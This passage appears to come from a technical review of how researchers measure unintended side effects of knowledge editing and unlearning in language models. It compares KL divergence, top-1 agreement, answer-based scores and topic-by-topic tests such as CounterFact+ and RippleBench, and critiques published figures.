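All four models had lower next-token entropy on the hazardous questions, though the difference is tiny for Yi-34B. Entropy also varies more between models than between the two sets of questions. The subject may not be the only reason for the gap, because Chen and colleagues included the answer options in the MMLU prompts and asked for an analysis, whereas the WMDP prompts contained only the question. When prompt formats differ between topics, it is easy to mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the topic.

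When a model declines to answer, its first few words are often highly predictable. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 per cent of a set of harmful requests, and a Gemma model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7 per cent. They also found that both models differed from their versions without safety training mainly in the first few tokens.

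If an edit lowers the probability that a model declines a request from 0.99 to 0.90, the model answers ten times as often, but the KL is only 0.071 nats, less than for the unsure model that went from 0.6 to 0.4. Top-1 agreement doesn't detect the change. If a different edit swaps two ways of declining, so that "I cannot" falls from 0.98 to 0.01 and "I am unable" rises from 0.01 to 0.98, the KL is 4.45 nats even though the model declines as often as before. On these topics, the share of requests that the model declines is more useful than either measure.

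### Short and long answers

Averaging over tokens dilutes a single error in a long answer, while summing over them exaggerates small shifts. A drift of 0.015 nats per token adds up to 4.5 nats over a 300-token essay, even if no fact has changed. A one-token answer gives the same total when its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

Models' outputs also tend to become more predictable as an answer goes on. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) convert the average entropy per token into a "branching factor", the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same entropy. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on tasks ranging from exam questions to news and stories. At the start of an answer, the branching factor was about 12 for base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and about 1.2 for models with that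 training.

A rough calculation shows how much this could affect a displacement measure. If an edit adds independent random noise of the same size to every token's score, the expected KL is proportional to $1-\sum_x P(x)^2$. That is 0.92 for 12 equally likely tokens and 0.09 for a split of 95.5 to 4.5 per cent, which has a branching factor of about 1.2. The same noise would therefore produce about 11 times as much KL in the first case, which corresponds to the start of the base model's answer. The true ratio could differ, since real distributions have other shapes and Yang, Li and Holtzman left out the least likely tokens when they computed entropy.

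In most of their tests, the branching factor fell as the answer grew, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. An edit is therefore less likely to disturb the later tokens of a long answer than its opening, which tends to lower the answer's per-token average. When they replaced the model's text with random tokens and let it continue, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. A test that uses a fixed reference answer may therefore give higher values on topics where the model would have worded its answer differently.

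Researchers also have to decide which tokens to count. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, study quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. They point out that averaging over every position, including the prompt, dilutes the signal from the answer, so one of their measures counts only response tokens. But it pools the tokens of all responses, which gives longer answers more weight. Suppose a test has 100 ten-token answers that each moved by 0.5 nats per token, and ten 500-token essays that each moved by 0.01. The pooled average is 0.092 nats per token. Averaging within each answer first, and then across answers, gives 0.455.

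### Averaging across topics

The same problem arises with whole topics. Suppose an edit moves the outputs by 0.01 nats on each of 90 prompts about geography and by 2.0 nats on each of ten prompts about medicine. There are at least three ways to sum this up:

- The mean over prompts is 0.209, a value that describes neither topic.
- The mean over topics is 1.005, because medicine now counts as much as geography.
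- The median over prompts is 0.01, which leaves out the damage to medicine entirely.

With ten geography prompts and 90 medical ones, the mean over prompts would be 1.801 and the median 2.0, although the model and the edit are the same. The mean over topics would still be 1.005, but it depends on where the topic boundaries are. Dividing medicine into three specialties would raise it to 1.503.

A high percentile can reveal damage that the median does not show. In the original example, the 95th percentile is 2.0, but it would not reflect damage limited to a topic that made up only 3 per cent of the prompts.

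Nikolić and colleagues compared several ways of summarizing KL on 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation with the combined score on a set of benchmarks was −0.72 for the mean KL, −0.69 for the median and −0.75 for the 99th percentile, so the choice of summary made little difference. But the KL values all came from one body of Wikipedia text, so the comparison doesn't show whether the choice matters on a set of prompts where the model's outputs move 200 times as far on one topic as on another.

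### Corrections, and what they lose

Dividing by the model's starting entropy does not reliably correct for confidence. It reduces the gap between the two equal pushes from a factor of 17 to 1.4, but widens the gap between the two changed answers from a factor of 56 to about 670. The divisor has to come from the original model, because unlearning can change entropy drastically. When Chen and colleagues applied NPO, a method that trains a model away from its original answers, to Zephyr-7B, the model's entropy on WMDP fell from 1.963 to 0.001. Even the original model's entropy can be close to zero on a topic it has learned well, which makes the quotient very large and unstable.

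A control edit can provide a similar correction without an entropy estimate. It resembles the edit under study in form and size but has different content, and researchers test both on the same prompts. For small changes, dividing one KL by the other cancels the factor $p(1-p)$ and leaves the square of the ratio of the two log-odds changes. The table gives both corrections for the earlier examples, using a control edit that lowers the log-odds by 0.5.

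| Probability of the first answer | Change in log-odds | KL | KL ÷ starting entropy | KL ÷ control KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.27 | −1 | 0.120 | 0.17 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 to 0.97 | −1 | 0.007 | 0.13 | 4.8 |
| 0.60 to 0.40 | −0.81 | 0.081 | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 to 0.01 | −9.19 | 4.50 | 80 | 3,070 |

Both corrections give equal pushes roughly the same score across topics, but both exaggerate a changed answer on topics where the model is confident. They are useful for measuring how hard an edit pushed, but not how many answers it changed. A control edit can also hide a real weakness. If every edit badly damages a topic, the edit under study and its control will both have a high KL, and their ratio will be near 1, which looks reassuring. Publishing the control's KL along with the ratio is therefore safer.

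Another common idea is to subtract a noise baseline. The baseline matters when the reference is a retrained model, since two training runs on the same data can produce different models. A direct comparison before and after an edit has, in principle, no noise to subtract, because two copies of the same model have a KL of zero on the same text. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the difference between seven training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. On 10,000 texts, the KL between runs was about 0.1 bits per byte of text. The median was 0.40 between various other models and their further-trained versions, and 0.44 between models and their 8-bit quantized versions.

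Kishino and colleagues also put the entropy of the texts at about 0.71 bits per byte, so changing the seed shifts the outputs by about a seventh of that entropy. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes models with different vocabularies comparable. But a baseline from a broad mix of texts may be wrong for any one topic, and Kishino and colleagues did not examine the effect of changing the domain.

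Subtraction also assumes that the KL from noise and the KL from the edit add up, which they generally don't. Suppose the initial probability is 0.5, and noise and the edit each lower the log-odds by 0.5. Either one alone gives a KL of 0.031 nats, but together they give 0.120. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.089, nearly three times the edit's own effect. If the noise instead raises the log-odds by 0.5, the two cancel and subtraction gives −0.031. Over many prompts, the errors average out only if noise and edit are unrelated, and even then the result depends on the model's confidence in each topic.

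Ranking editing methods within each topic avoids comparing the sizes of their effects across topics. Liu and colleagues ranked ten editing methods by how little they disturbed unrelated prompts, once on CounterFact and once on ZsRE. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was 0.75 when they measured disturbance with KL and 0.97 when they used top-1 agreement.

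Most of the disagreement between the KL rankings comes from one method, WISE, which had the lowest KL on CounterFact (0.09) but only the seventh lowest on ZsRE (1.75). WISE ranked first on both sets by top-1 agreement, but its agreement was 97.7 per cent on CounterFact and 53.1 per cent on ZsRE. Despite ranking first, it changed the most likely token on nearly half of the ZsRE prompts. A method can also rank well because it does very little, and WISE installed only 18 per cent of the CounterFact edits.

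Chen and colleagues use a measure with a fixed scale, the accuracy of a classifier at distinguishing the original model's replies from the unlearned model's. Guessing gives 50 per cent on any topic, and an accuracy of $a$ means the total variation between the two models' replies is at least $2a-1$. After Zephyr-7B was unlearned with RMU, a method that scrambles internal representations of the forget set, a classifier distinguished the two versions' replies with 90.6 per cent accuracy on WMDP, which implies a total variation of at least 0.81, but with only 53.7 per cent accuracy on MMLU.

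However, low accuracy can reflect a weak classifier. A classifier that read the model's internal activations reached 98.6 per cent accuracy on the same MMLU prompts. Accuracy can also be too close to its maximum to compare the two sets. After NPO, the text classifier was more than 99 per cent accurate on both.

Reporting topics separately avoids the averaging problem and lets readers see each topic's starting entropy and changed answers along with its KL. But methods are harder to compare without a single number, and each topic's results are noisier because they come from fewer test prompts. If the edit affected none of 20 independent topics and each had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be 64 per cent.

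Figures reported separately still need to be judged by separate standards. Nikolić and colleagues found that KL no longer predicted benchmark scores once it fell below about 0.064 for their Qwen model and 0.027 for Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter programming model. A KL of 0.04 was therefore informative for Devstral but not for Qwen. The relationship also varied between tasks. Among the 17 Qwen versions closest to the original, a higher KL went with lower scores on visual math problems when the model reasoned before answering, with a correlation of −0.51. On the programming test HumanEval, the correlation was +0.20 and not significant. They suggest that one wrong token can spoil a calculation, while many different programs can solve the same problem.

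## Controlled experiments that vary the strength of an edit

A measure of displacement should rise when someone deliberately makes an edit more disruptive. Researchers have checked this by repeating the edit just before asking about an unrelated fact and by weakening the part of an editing method that protects other facts.

### Prompts that repeat the edit

In 2023 Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues noticed that a GPT-2 model they had edited to place the Louvre in Rome also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the text had just mentioned the Louvre. CounterFact's unrelated prompts are about other subjects, so they don't trigger this spillover.

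The CounterFact+ test set puts the edited statement in front of each unrelated prompt. For example, one edit makes the model give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. CounterFact then tests the model with "The native language of Montesquieu is", for which the right answer is French. The right answer is the same when CounterFact+ uses "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

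They made one edit at a time to three models with 355 million to 6 billion parameters, using ROME, MEMIT and FT-L. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, while FT-L trains a single layer further and limits how far its weights can move. The table gives the results for the largest model, GPT-J. The pass rates come from the preference test.

| Method | Pass rate, CounterFact | Pass rate, CounterFact+ | Increase in KL |
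|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | – |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% | 1.6 times |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 11 times |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 5 times |

The published KL values seem to be on the wrong scale, but a constant error cancels in these ratios.

The unedited model also fell by 20 points, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues attribute to recency bias, a tendency to repeat recent text in its prompt. The edits can therefore account for only part of each fall, roughly 26 points for ROME and 5 for FT-L. KL avoids this problem because the edited and unedited models are given the same prompt, so the comparison already accounts for the added sentence's effect on the unedited model.

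CounterFact+ also changed which method had the highest pass rate, from MEMIT on CounterFact to FT-L. But FT-L's edits carry over less well to new wordings of the question, so it may cause less spillover partly because it teaches the model less.

KL and the pass rate didn't always rank the methods in the same order. On CounterFact+ with GPT-2 XL, MEMIT had a slightly lower KL than FT-L, but it passed only 32 per cent of the prompts against FT-L's 38, because it more often moved the outputs toward the edited answer.

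### Weakening the protection in steps

CounterFact+ keeps the edit fixed and varies the prompt. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues instead varied the edit, using MEMIT with different values of λ, the weight the method puts on protecting other facts. They tried values from 150 to 1.5 million, where the usual value is 15,000. At each value they edited 2,000 facts into the model in a single batch, because if the edits were made one after another, each would alter the internal states on which the next depends. They used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the much older GPT-2 XL, and avoided newer models that might have seen the test questions in training.

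These are the results for Llama-3 on unrelated prompts. Top-1 agreement and the two answer-based scores are percentages.

| λ | CounterFact: KL | Top-1 agreement | Preference test | ZsRE: KL | Top-1 agreement | Teacher-forced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 100 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.5 |
| 1.5 × 10⁶ | 0.015 | 95.4 | 89.7 | 0.046 | 82.6 | 39.4 |
| 1.5 × 10⁵ | 0.127 | 86.5 | 89.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 | 42.2 |
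| 1.5 × 10⁴ | 0.431 | 76.8 | 87.7 | 0.659 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| 1.5 × 10³ | 0.539 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 0.761 | 38.4 | 43.1 |
| 1.5 × 10² | 0.552 | 74.1 | 87.1 | 1.032 | 29.4 | 42.9 |

On CounterFact, KL was 37 times as high at the weakest protection as at the strongest, and top-1 agreement was 21 points lower. The preference score varied by only 2.6 points on its 100-point scale, and the exact-string score by 2.5. At the usual setting, the 2,000 edits changed the most likely first token on 23 per cent of the unrelated prompts but lowered the preference score by only 1.6 points, so anyone who saw only that score would conclude that the edits had almost no side effects.

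Liu and colleagues then used Kendall's tau to compare each score with how much the edits disturbed the model's internal representations of other facts. Tau was 1.00 for KL and all the top-k overlaps on both test sets. On CounterFact, it was 0.87 for the preference test and 0.20 for the exact-string test.

They call the correlations of the answer-based scores weak, but that description doesn't fit the preference test. Six models form 15 pairs, and a tau of 0.87 means that only one pair, the unedited model and the most lightly edited one, is out of order. The test puts the five edited models in the right order, so its weakness on Llama-3 is the tiny range of its scores.

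The answer-based scores have a worse problem on ZsRE, where both mostly rose as the protection weakened. Liu and colleagues report tau as an absolute value, so the figures of 0.73 for the exact-string test and 0.60 for teacher-forced accuracy don't show that the scores moved in the wrong direction. Someone choosing λ by teacher-forced accuracy would pick the usual setting over one that protects other facts 100 times as strongly, and would rank the unedited model last.

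On CounterFact, the preference test was more sensitive in the other two models, falling from 77.8 to 68.4 per cent for GPT-2 XL and from 85.8 to 68.5 for Qwen, where it followed the internal disturbance perfectly. Its near-total insensitivity therefore seems to be specific to Llama-3. On ZsRE, KL went out of order for Qwen. It rose to 5.02 at the second-weakest protection and then dropped to 4.76 at the weakest, while top-1 agreement kept falling, from 5.6 to 4.5 per cent. The drop in KL may be real, since the internal disturbance also shrank in three of the five edited layers between those two settings. The average disturbance rose only because the first edited layer changed so much.

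### Why the answer-based scores stay flat or rise

The unedited Llama-3 agreed with the answer key on only about 33 per cent of the sampled ZsRE questions and 51 per cent of the CounterFact ones. On the remaining prompts, an edit has no matching answer to spoil, so the scores reflect other things, such as which of two names is more common. On CounterFact, the model still passed the preference test on 81.2 per cent of those prompts, compared with 97.6 per cent of the prompts where its reply agreed with the key. These percentages depend on a single automated judge, GPT-5-nano, but only large errors in its judgements would change the conclusion.

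This explains why a score might stay flat, but not why it would rise. The rise probably comes from the format of the edits. ZsRE edits are questions with short, bare answers, such as a name. After 2,000 of them, a model may start to answer other questions in the same style, which brings its output closer to the answer key even if the edits added no relevant knowledge. The exact-string score fits this explanation, rising from 0.2 per cent for the unedited Llama-3 to 5.2 per cent at the usual setting. Liu and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

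If it is right, some of the 0.659 nats of KL on ZsRE could come from a change of style, such as opening with a name instead of "The". Finding out how much would require comparing the full answers before and after the edit.

### Ten editing methods compared

Liu and colleagues also ran ten editing methods with 2,000 edits each. The table shows the results for Llama-3, with methods ordered by KL on CounterFact. "Edits installed" is the success rate on the CounterFact edits, and the other percentages come from unrelated prompts.

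| Method | Edits installed | CounterFact: KL | Preference test | ZsRE: KL | Top-1 agreement | Teacher-forced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6 | 0 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.6 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 0.09 | 83.4 | 1.75 | 53.1 | 39.3 |
| RECT | 96.8 | 0.42 | 87.9 | 0.58 | 46.6 | 43.3 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 0.43 | 87.7 | 0.59 | 46.0 | 43.3 |
| NAMET | 97.4 | 0.43 | 87.7 | 0.61 | 44.1 | 43.7 |
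| PRUNE | 97.5 | 0.43 | 87.8 | 0.59 | 46.2 | 43.3 |
| EMMET | 99.8 | 0.54 | 87.3 | 0.69 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 0.63 | 87.2 | 0.92 | 32.6 | 45.3 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 1.09 | 84.1 | 2.19 | 13.8 | 48.0 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 1.15 | 83.9 | 2.29 | 13.1 | 47.8 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 5.62 | 49.2 | 3.51 | 1.7 | 36.7 |

Teacher-forced accuracy is most clearly misleading for AdaEdit. On ZsRE, AdaEdit changed the most likely first token on 86 per cent of the unrelated questions, with a KL of 2.19. The edit should have left these answers unchanged, but teacher-forced accuracy on them rose from 38.6 to 48.0 per cent, the highest of the ten. RLEdit changed the first token on 98 per cent of the questions but lost only 1.9 points of teacher-forced accuracy.

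The results for WISE point to a weakness in the KL measure. WISE had by far the lowest KL on CounterFact, but its preference score fell by 5.9 points, more than for any method except RLEdit. This is possibly because the KL covers only the first token of the answer, while the preference test uses the probability of the whole answer. WISE may have left the first token almost unchanged and altered later ones. On ZsRE its KL was 1.75, although it installed almost nothing there, raising the success rate only from 38.1 to 40.6 per cent.

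Small differences in KL between methods are weak evidence that the methods differ. Liu and colleagues report a KL of 0.66 for MEMIT on ZsRE in the λ experiment and 0.59 in this comparison, apparently at the same setting. That difference is larger than the spread among RECT, MEMIT, NAMET and PRUNE.

To decide which measures to trust, Liu and colleagues assumed that how much a method disturbs other facts depends mostly on the method, so a good measure should rank the methods similarly on both test sets. The average tau between the rankings was 0.10 for the two answer-based scores and 0.82 for KL and the three top-k overlaps. The gap was also wide for GPT-2 XL (0.11 versus 0.62) and Qwen (−0.18 versus 0.72).

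One of the two answer-based correlations compares the preference test on CounterFact with teacher-forced accuracy on ZsRE, because ZsRE has no edited answer to compare with the old one. These tests could easily disagree even if both were good. The published values also match a calculation that includes the unedited model as an eleventh method. Under KL and top-k overlap, the unedited model ranks first on both sets by definition, which favors those measures. Without it, the Llama-3 averages are about 0.12 and 0.77, so the advantage shrinks a little but remains large.

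Consistent rankings don't show that a measure detects damage. If AdaEdit and PMET change the style of answers more than MEMIT does, KL will rank them below MEMIT on both test sets, even if no fact has changed.

### What the λ experiment can establish

The same limit applies to the perfect correlations with internal disturbance. The protection term limits how far the edit moves the model's internal representations, and KL measures how far the outputs moved. Both movements are zero for an unedited model, and both tend to grow as the weights move further. The experiment shows that KL and top-k overlap are sensitive to the size of a change, which the answer-based scores on Llama-3 mostly weren't, but it can't show that the change was harmful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection doesn't fully determine locality.

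They also don't report how many of the 2,000 edits succeeded at each λ. With very strong protection, the outputs may have moved so little because the edits failed.

In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report both sides of this trade-off for their protection method, EVK-Align, which penalizes the KL divergence between the original and edited models on noisy versions of the edit prompt. Making the penalty ten times as strong on Llama-3 raised CounterFact's locality score from 78.3 to 80.5 per cent. It also lowered the share of edits that worked from 99.3 to 98.1 per cent, and the share that carried over to new wordings from 90.4 to 89.4 per cent. Both drops were small over this range of penalty strengths, which was much narrower than the range in the λ experiment.

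Their results also suggest that the answer-based scores can detect heavier damage. MEMIT's locality score on CounterFact was 70.1 per cent after 1,000 edits in batches of 100, compared with 87.7 per cent after Liu and colleagues installed 2,000 facts at once. The two teams' setups may differ in other ways, but successive batches are known to do more harm because each one edits an already altered model.

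Only some later papers use the newer measures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds KL divergence and top-k overlap to the usual locality scores, using 200 edits from each test set. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still defines locality by whether the probability of the original answer stays the same.

*KLOD* (2026), which introduces an editing method, measures KL beyond the first token. On unrelated prompts, it computes KL at every position in the prompt and the reference answer. On the edit prompt itself, it can also discount the wanted change by removing the new answer, rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1, and computing KL on those. Suppose a model gives Humphrey's employer as the Illinois institute with probability 0.90, MIT with 0.05 and Stanford with 0.05, and an edit changes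 these to 0.09, 0.905 and 0.005. The ordinary KL is 2.04 nats. The second KL is zero because the edit didn't change the relative probabilities of the other two answers. With MIT removed, Illinois has 94.7 per cent of the remaining probability both before and after.

A measure based on a reference answer, even one that covers every token, can miss changes in the text the model generates. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) reports that a ROME-edited model's written answers changed noticeably, while its probabilities of "Yes" and "No" stayed almost the same.

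### Prompts that share the edit's wording

Rizwan and colleagues tested whether an edit spreads to unrelated prompts merely because they resemble it. They made 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, which removes the part of each change that would affect a sample of other facts. They tested two sets of unrelated prompts. The first set puts a different subject into the edit's sentence, so "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" becomes "The mother tongue of Montesquieu is". The second set, written by GPT-5.2-mini, tests unrelated facts without using the edit's wording, as in "Montesquieu grew up speaking".

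They combined measures of displacement with the rate of leaked answers, which is the share of prompts where the edited model's most likely tokens include an edited answer for that type of fact.

| Measure | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.290 | 0.242 |
| Total variation | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| Most likely token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Edited answer in the top 20 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
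| Edited answer in the top 50 | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Edited answer in the top 100 | 14.2% | 7.2% |

The two divergences cover only tokens in either model's top 20, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

Every measure is higher for similarly worded prompts, but only the leak count shows whether the edited answers themselves are spreading to other prompts. The edits changed the most likely token on more than half of the similarly worded prompts, yet an edited answer reached the top 20 on only one prompt in 43, so most of the displacement was not a leak of the edited answers. The difference in leaks between the two sets of prompts is also tiny in the top 20 and becomes clear only further down the list, where a token is unlikely to appear in an answer.

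The count is also flawed because it covers only the edited model. "English" may already have been among the original model's top 100 tokens for Montesquieu's native language, and the prompt's wording could affect that too. Subtracting the original model's count would fix this. The rewording may also have changed the model's confidence before the edit, and confidence alone can change a divergence. Still, the leak count and the divergences agree on which set the edits affected more.

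The displacement is large for a method designed to protect other facts. In the ten-method comparison, AlphaEdit changed the most likely token on about 29 per cent of the unrelated CounterFact prompts, roughly half the rate here. That experiment made all its edits at once and used different prompts, so the difference can't be attributed to any one cause.

### Looking for interference beyond the standard prompts

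All these tests use prompts that someone wrote, and an edit could do damage that none of the prompts covers. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried to address this with EVK-Bench, which needs no written prompts beyond the original ones. A model turns each token of a prompt into a vector before processing it. EVK-Bench adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, the relation (such as "mother tongue") or the whole prompt, which produces inputs that are close to the original but don't correspond exactly to any text. It gives the same noisy input to the original and edited models and compares their final internal states by cosine similarity, scaled so that 100 means the two states point in the same direction. The researchers built 6,000 such inputs from 2,000 CounterFact prompts.

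After 1,000 edits to Llama-3, the score on noisy inputs was 83.7 for MEMIT, 83.3 for AlphaEdit, 74.1 for PRUNE and 52.1 for ROME. Their CounterFact locality scores were 70.1, 77.2, 56.2 and 45.2 per cent, respectively. PRUNE is third and ROME last on both tests. The main difference is that AlphaEdit has a clear lead on CounterFact but no lead on the noisy inputs.

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that conventional tests overestimate these methods, because success rates often exceed 90 per cent while the scores on noisy inputs are below 90. These numbers aren't comparable, since one is a share of successful edits and the other is the cosine of an angle. The inputs are also a problem because they come from prompts about the edited facts. If the noise is mild enough to leave the question recognizable, the edited model ought to respond differently, but EVK-Bench counts that as unwanted drift. Similar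 internal states also don't guarantee similar outputs. The test is best seen as a way to search for disturbance that takes little compute, and its findings then have to be confirmed with real prompts.

Another approach is to test whether an edit makes the model less certain of its answers. In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an edit that changes which team the basketball player Klay Thompson plays for. When asked whether his teammate Steph Curry had ever changed teams, the original model answered that Curry had only played for the Golden State Warriors. The edited model answered that Curry had won championships with the Warriors and, in 2019, with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still got a perfect locality score. That score typically depends on the first token of the answer, so an answer can pass even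 if it goes wrong right after that token.

To detect such cases, Gu and colleagues write several paraphrases of a question and sample several answers to each. They average two kinds of variation, the variation among answers to the same wording and the drift in meaning from one wording to another. With $U$ for that average, the score is the relative increase after the edit:

$$\Delta U=\frac{U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}}.$$

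They compared this score with human ratings of the answers to 20 questions and related probes, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Method | Locality | Average rating before | Average rating after | Increase in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 3.75 | 3.32 | 35% |
| MEMIT | 81.6% | 3.77 | 3.08 | 43% |
| ROME | 84.1% | 2.78 | 2.18 | 54% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that uncertainty rises where people see worse answers, but their evidence is weak. The ratings after editing follow the same order as the increases in uncertainty, but MEMIT's rating, not ROME's, fell by the most points. ROME's rating before editing is also almost a full point lower than the others, though these ratings should be about the same if the questions and the unedited model were the same. Ratings fell after every kind of edit, but three methods and 20 questions are too few to establish that the uncertainty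 score predicts how far they fall.

On a larger scale, uncertainty rose in all 36 tested combinations of method, model and test set, by between 12 and 87 per cent. One method, IKE, puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, yet its increases of 16 to 79 per cent were similar to the rest. Damage to the weights therefore can't be the whole explanation. When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may divide its probability between the two answers.

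Gu and colleagues also examined the protections built into editing methods. ROME includes a KL penalty meant to preserve the model's other behavior. When they removed it, the locality score for single edits on ZsRE went from 98.39 to 98.28 per cent. Either the penalty does almost nothing for a single edit or the score can't detect what it does. They found that AlphaEdit fully protects fewer than 20 of the more than 10,000 dimensions in the edited layer's input, which may explain why it still disturbs unrelated prompts.

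They then added a penalty for disturbing five randomly chosen subjects and gradually increased its weight. ROME normally runs for about 25 steps. As the weight grew, the number of steps needed to converge rose from 21 to 371, and above a weight of 0.05 the edit had not converged after 1,000. Protecting other subjects clearly made the edit harder, but the experiment doesn't measure how far the outputs moved.

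Displacement can also be large without any rise in uncertainty, as would happen if an edit made a model switch from a correct answer to a false one and repeat the false one however the question was worded.

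## Tests that measure change topic by topic

An average can hide severe damage to a few topics, so several recent studies group test questions by subject or by closeness to the target and report the change for each group. Most measure accuracy, which is less sensitive than KL divergence but easier to interpret.

### A scale of distance from the target

Unlearning studies usually compare a forget set with a general exam such as MMLU, so they don't measure changes in the topics in between. A model made to forget how to weaponize anthrax might lose much of ordinary bacteriology and still do well on law and history. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) tests these intermediate topics with questions at 200 distances from the target.

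They start with the knowledge-delta, which is the accuracy a model loses on one concept. If $U(\theta,c)$ is the accuracy of the original model $\theta$ on concept $c$, and $\theta'$ is the changed model, then

$$\Delta(c)=U(\theta,c)-U(\theta',c).$$

Their ripple effect is the average knowledge-delta over the set $C_x$ of all concepts at distance $x$ from the target:

$$R(x)=\frac{1}{|C_x|}\sum_{c\in C_x}\Delta(c).$$

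Cohen and colleagues used "ripple effect" mainly for facts that follow logically from an edit. Here the term covers any change in accuracy on topics with similar content. Flu vaccines and COVID vaccines count as similar topics, although facts about one don't follow from facts about the other.

The test takes four steps to build and run:

1. A language model names the topic of each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. A question about the production of anthrax toxin, for example, gets the topic *Bacillus anthracis*.
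2. A search system compares the embedding of that topic with those of Wikipedia articles and returns the 1,000 closest. An article's rank in this list is its semantic distance, and the test uses every fifth rank.
3. One language model extracts facts from each article, and another turns them into five multiple-choice questions.
4. The original and unlearned models answer the questions, and the researchers plot accuracy against distance.

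This produced 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics. For the topic "Influenza B virus", the first ten or so ranks contain near-identical subjects such as influenza A. Avian influenza comes between ranks 10 and 50, herd immunity between 250 and 500, and unrelated articles such as "Lists of films" beyond 500.

Rank depends on how many articles Wikipedia has on a subject, so the same rank can reflect different degrees of relatedness. An article at rank 400 may still be closely related to influenza, while one at rank 50 may have little to do with the Hadza people of Tanzania, a sparsely covered subject. Words with several meanings cause other errors. The closest article to "Agent Orange", the herbicide, is about an album, and the sixth closest is "Blood orange". Rinberg and colleagues found surprising matches in fewer than 1 per cent of the cases they checked by hand. Such errors tend to flatten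 the curve, because they put unrelated articles near the target and related ones far away.

Counting the same article at more than one distance probably flattens it more. Suppose an article on plague is the third closest to one target and the 600th closest to another. Rinberg and colleagues count it at both distances, so accuracy lost because the article is close to the first target also appears as damage at distance 600. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would prevent this. They considered doing so but chose the simpler method.

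### What happened after unlearning

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight publicly available unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method. The original model's accuracy was high at every distance. All eight unlearned versions lost accuracy sharply at distance 1. The loss shrank as distance grew, but some remained beyond distance 50.

The largest losses came from GradDiff, which trains a model to do badly on the forget set and well on other text, and TAR, which also trains it to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. Both cut accuracy at distance 1 by more than 25 per cent relative to the original model, and accuracy stayed well below the original at all distances. Losses were smaller for RR, which redirects internal states on the unwanted topics, and for a version of RMU with adversarial training. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that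 doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased.

A loss that persists among unrelated articles is better described as general damage than as spillover from biology. The far end of the curve gives an estimate of this damage, although the repeated articles probably make the estimate too high. The additional loss near the target is specific to the subject. Small bumps in a curve mean little because they come from the questions and appear at the same distances for every method.

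Accuracy on the original WMDP questions fell much further than accuracy at distance 1. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular questions instead of the concepts behind them, and that words with several meanings add misleading neighbors. The two sets of questions also differ in content, since WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and the generated questions cover whatever an encyclopedia article contains, including much that the unlearning did not target.

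They also tested each method at eight points during unlearning. Accuracy fell steadily with RMU, while with ELM and GradDiff it fell and then partly recovered. At distances 1, 50 and 500, the methods that lowered accuracy most near the target also tended to lower it most further away.

Rinberg and colleagues expect a large loss near the target and a small one far from it. They let whoever uses the test decide the ideal shape of the curve in between, because different uses need different trade-offs between forgetting and retention.

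### Changes that accuracy does not register

If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly both before and after unlearning, the knowledge-delta is zero, even if all 60 wrong answers changed to other wrong answers or the model lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 others. A knowledge-delta is therefore only a lower limit on the share of answers that changed. A loss of 10 percentage points means at least 10 per cent of the answers changed, but the share could be much higher.

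Starting accuracy also affects the size of the loss. Suppose a model knows some answers, guesses the rest from four options, and then forgets half of what it knew about each of two topics. On the topic where it started at 90 per cent, its accuracy falls to 57.5 per cent, a knowledge-delta of 32.5 points. On a harder topic where it started at 40 per cent, its accuracy falls to 32.5 per cent, a knowledge-delta of only 7.5 points.

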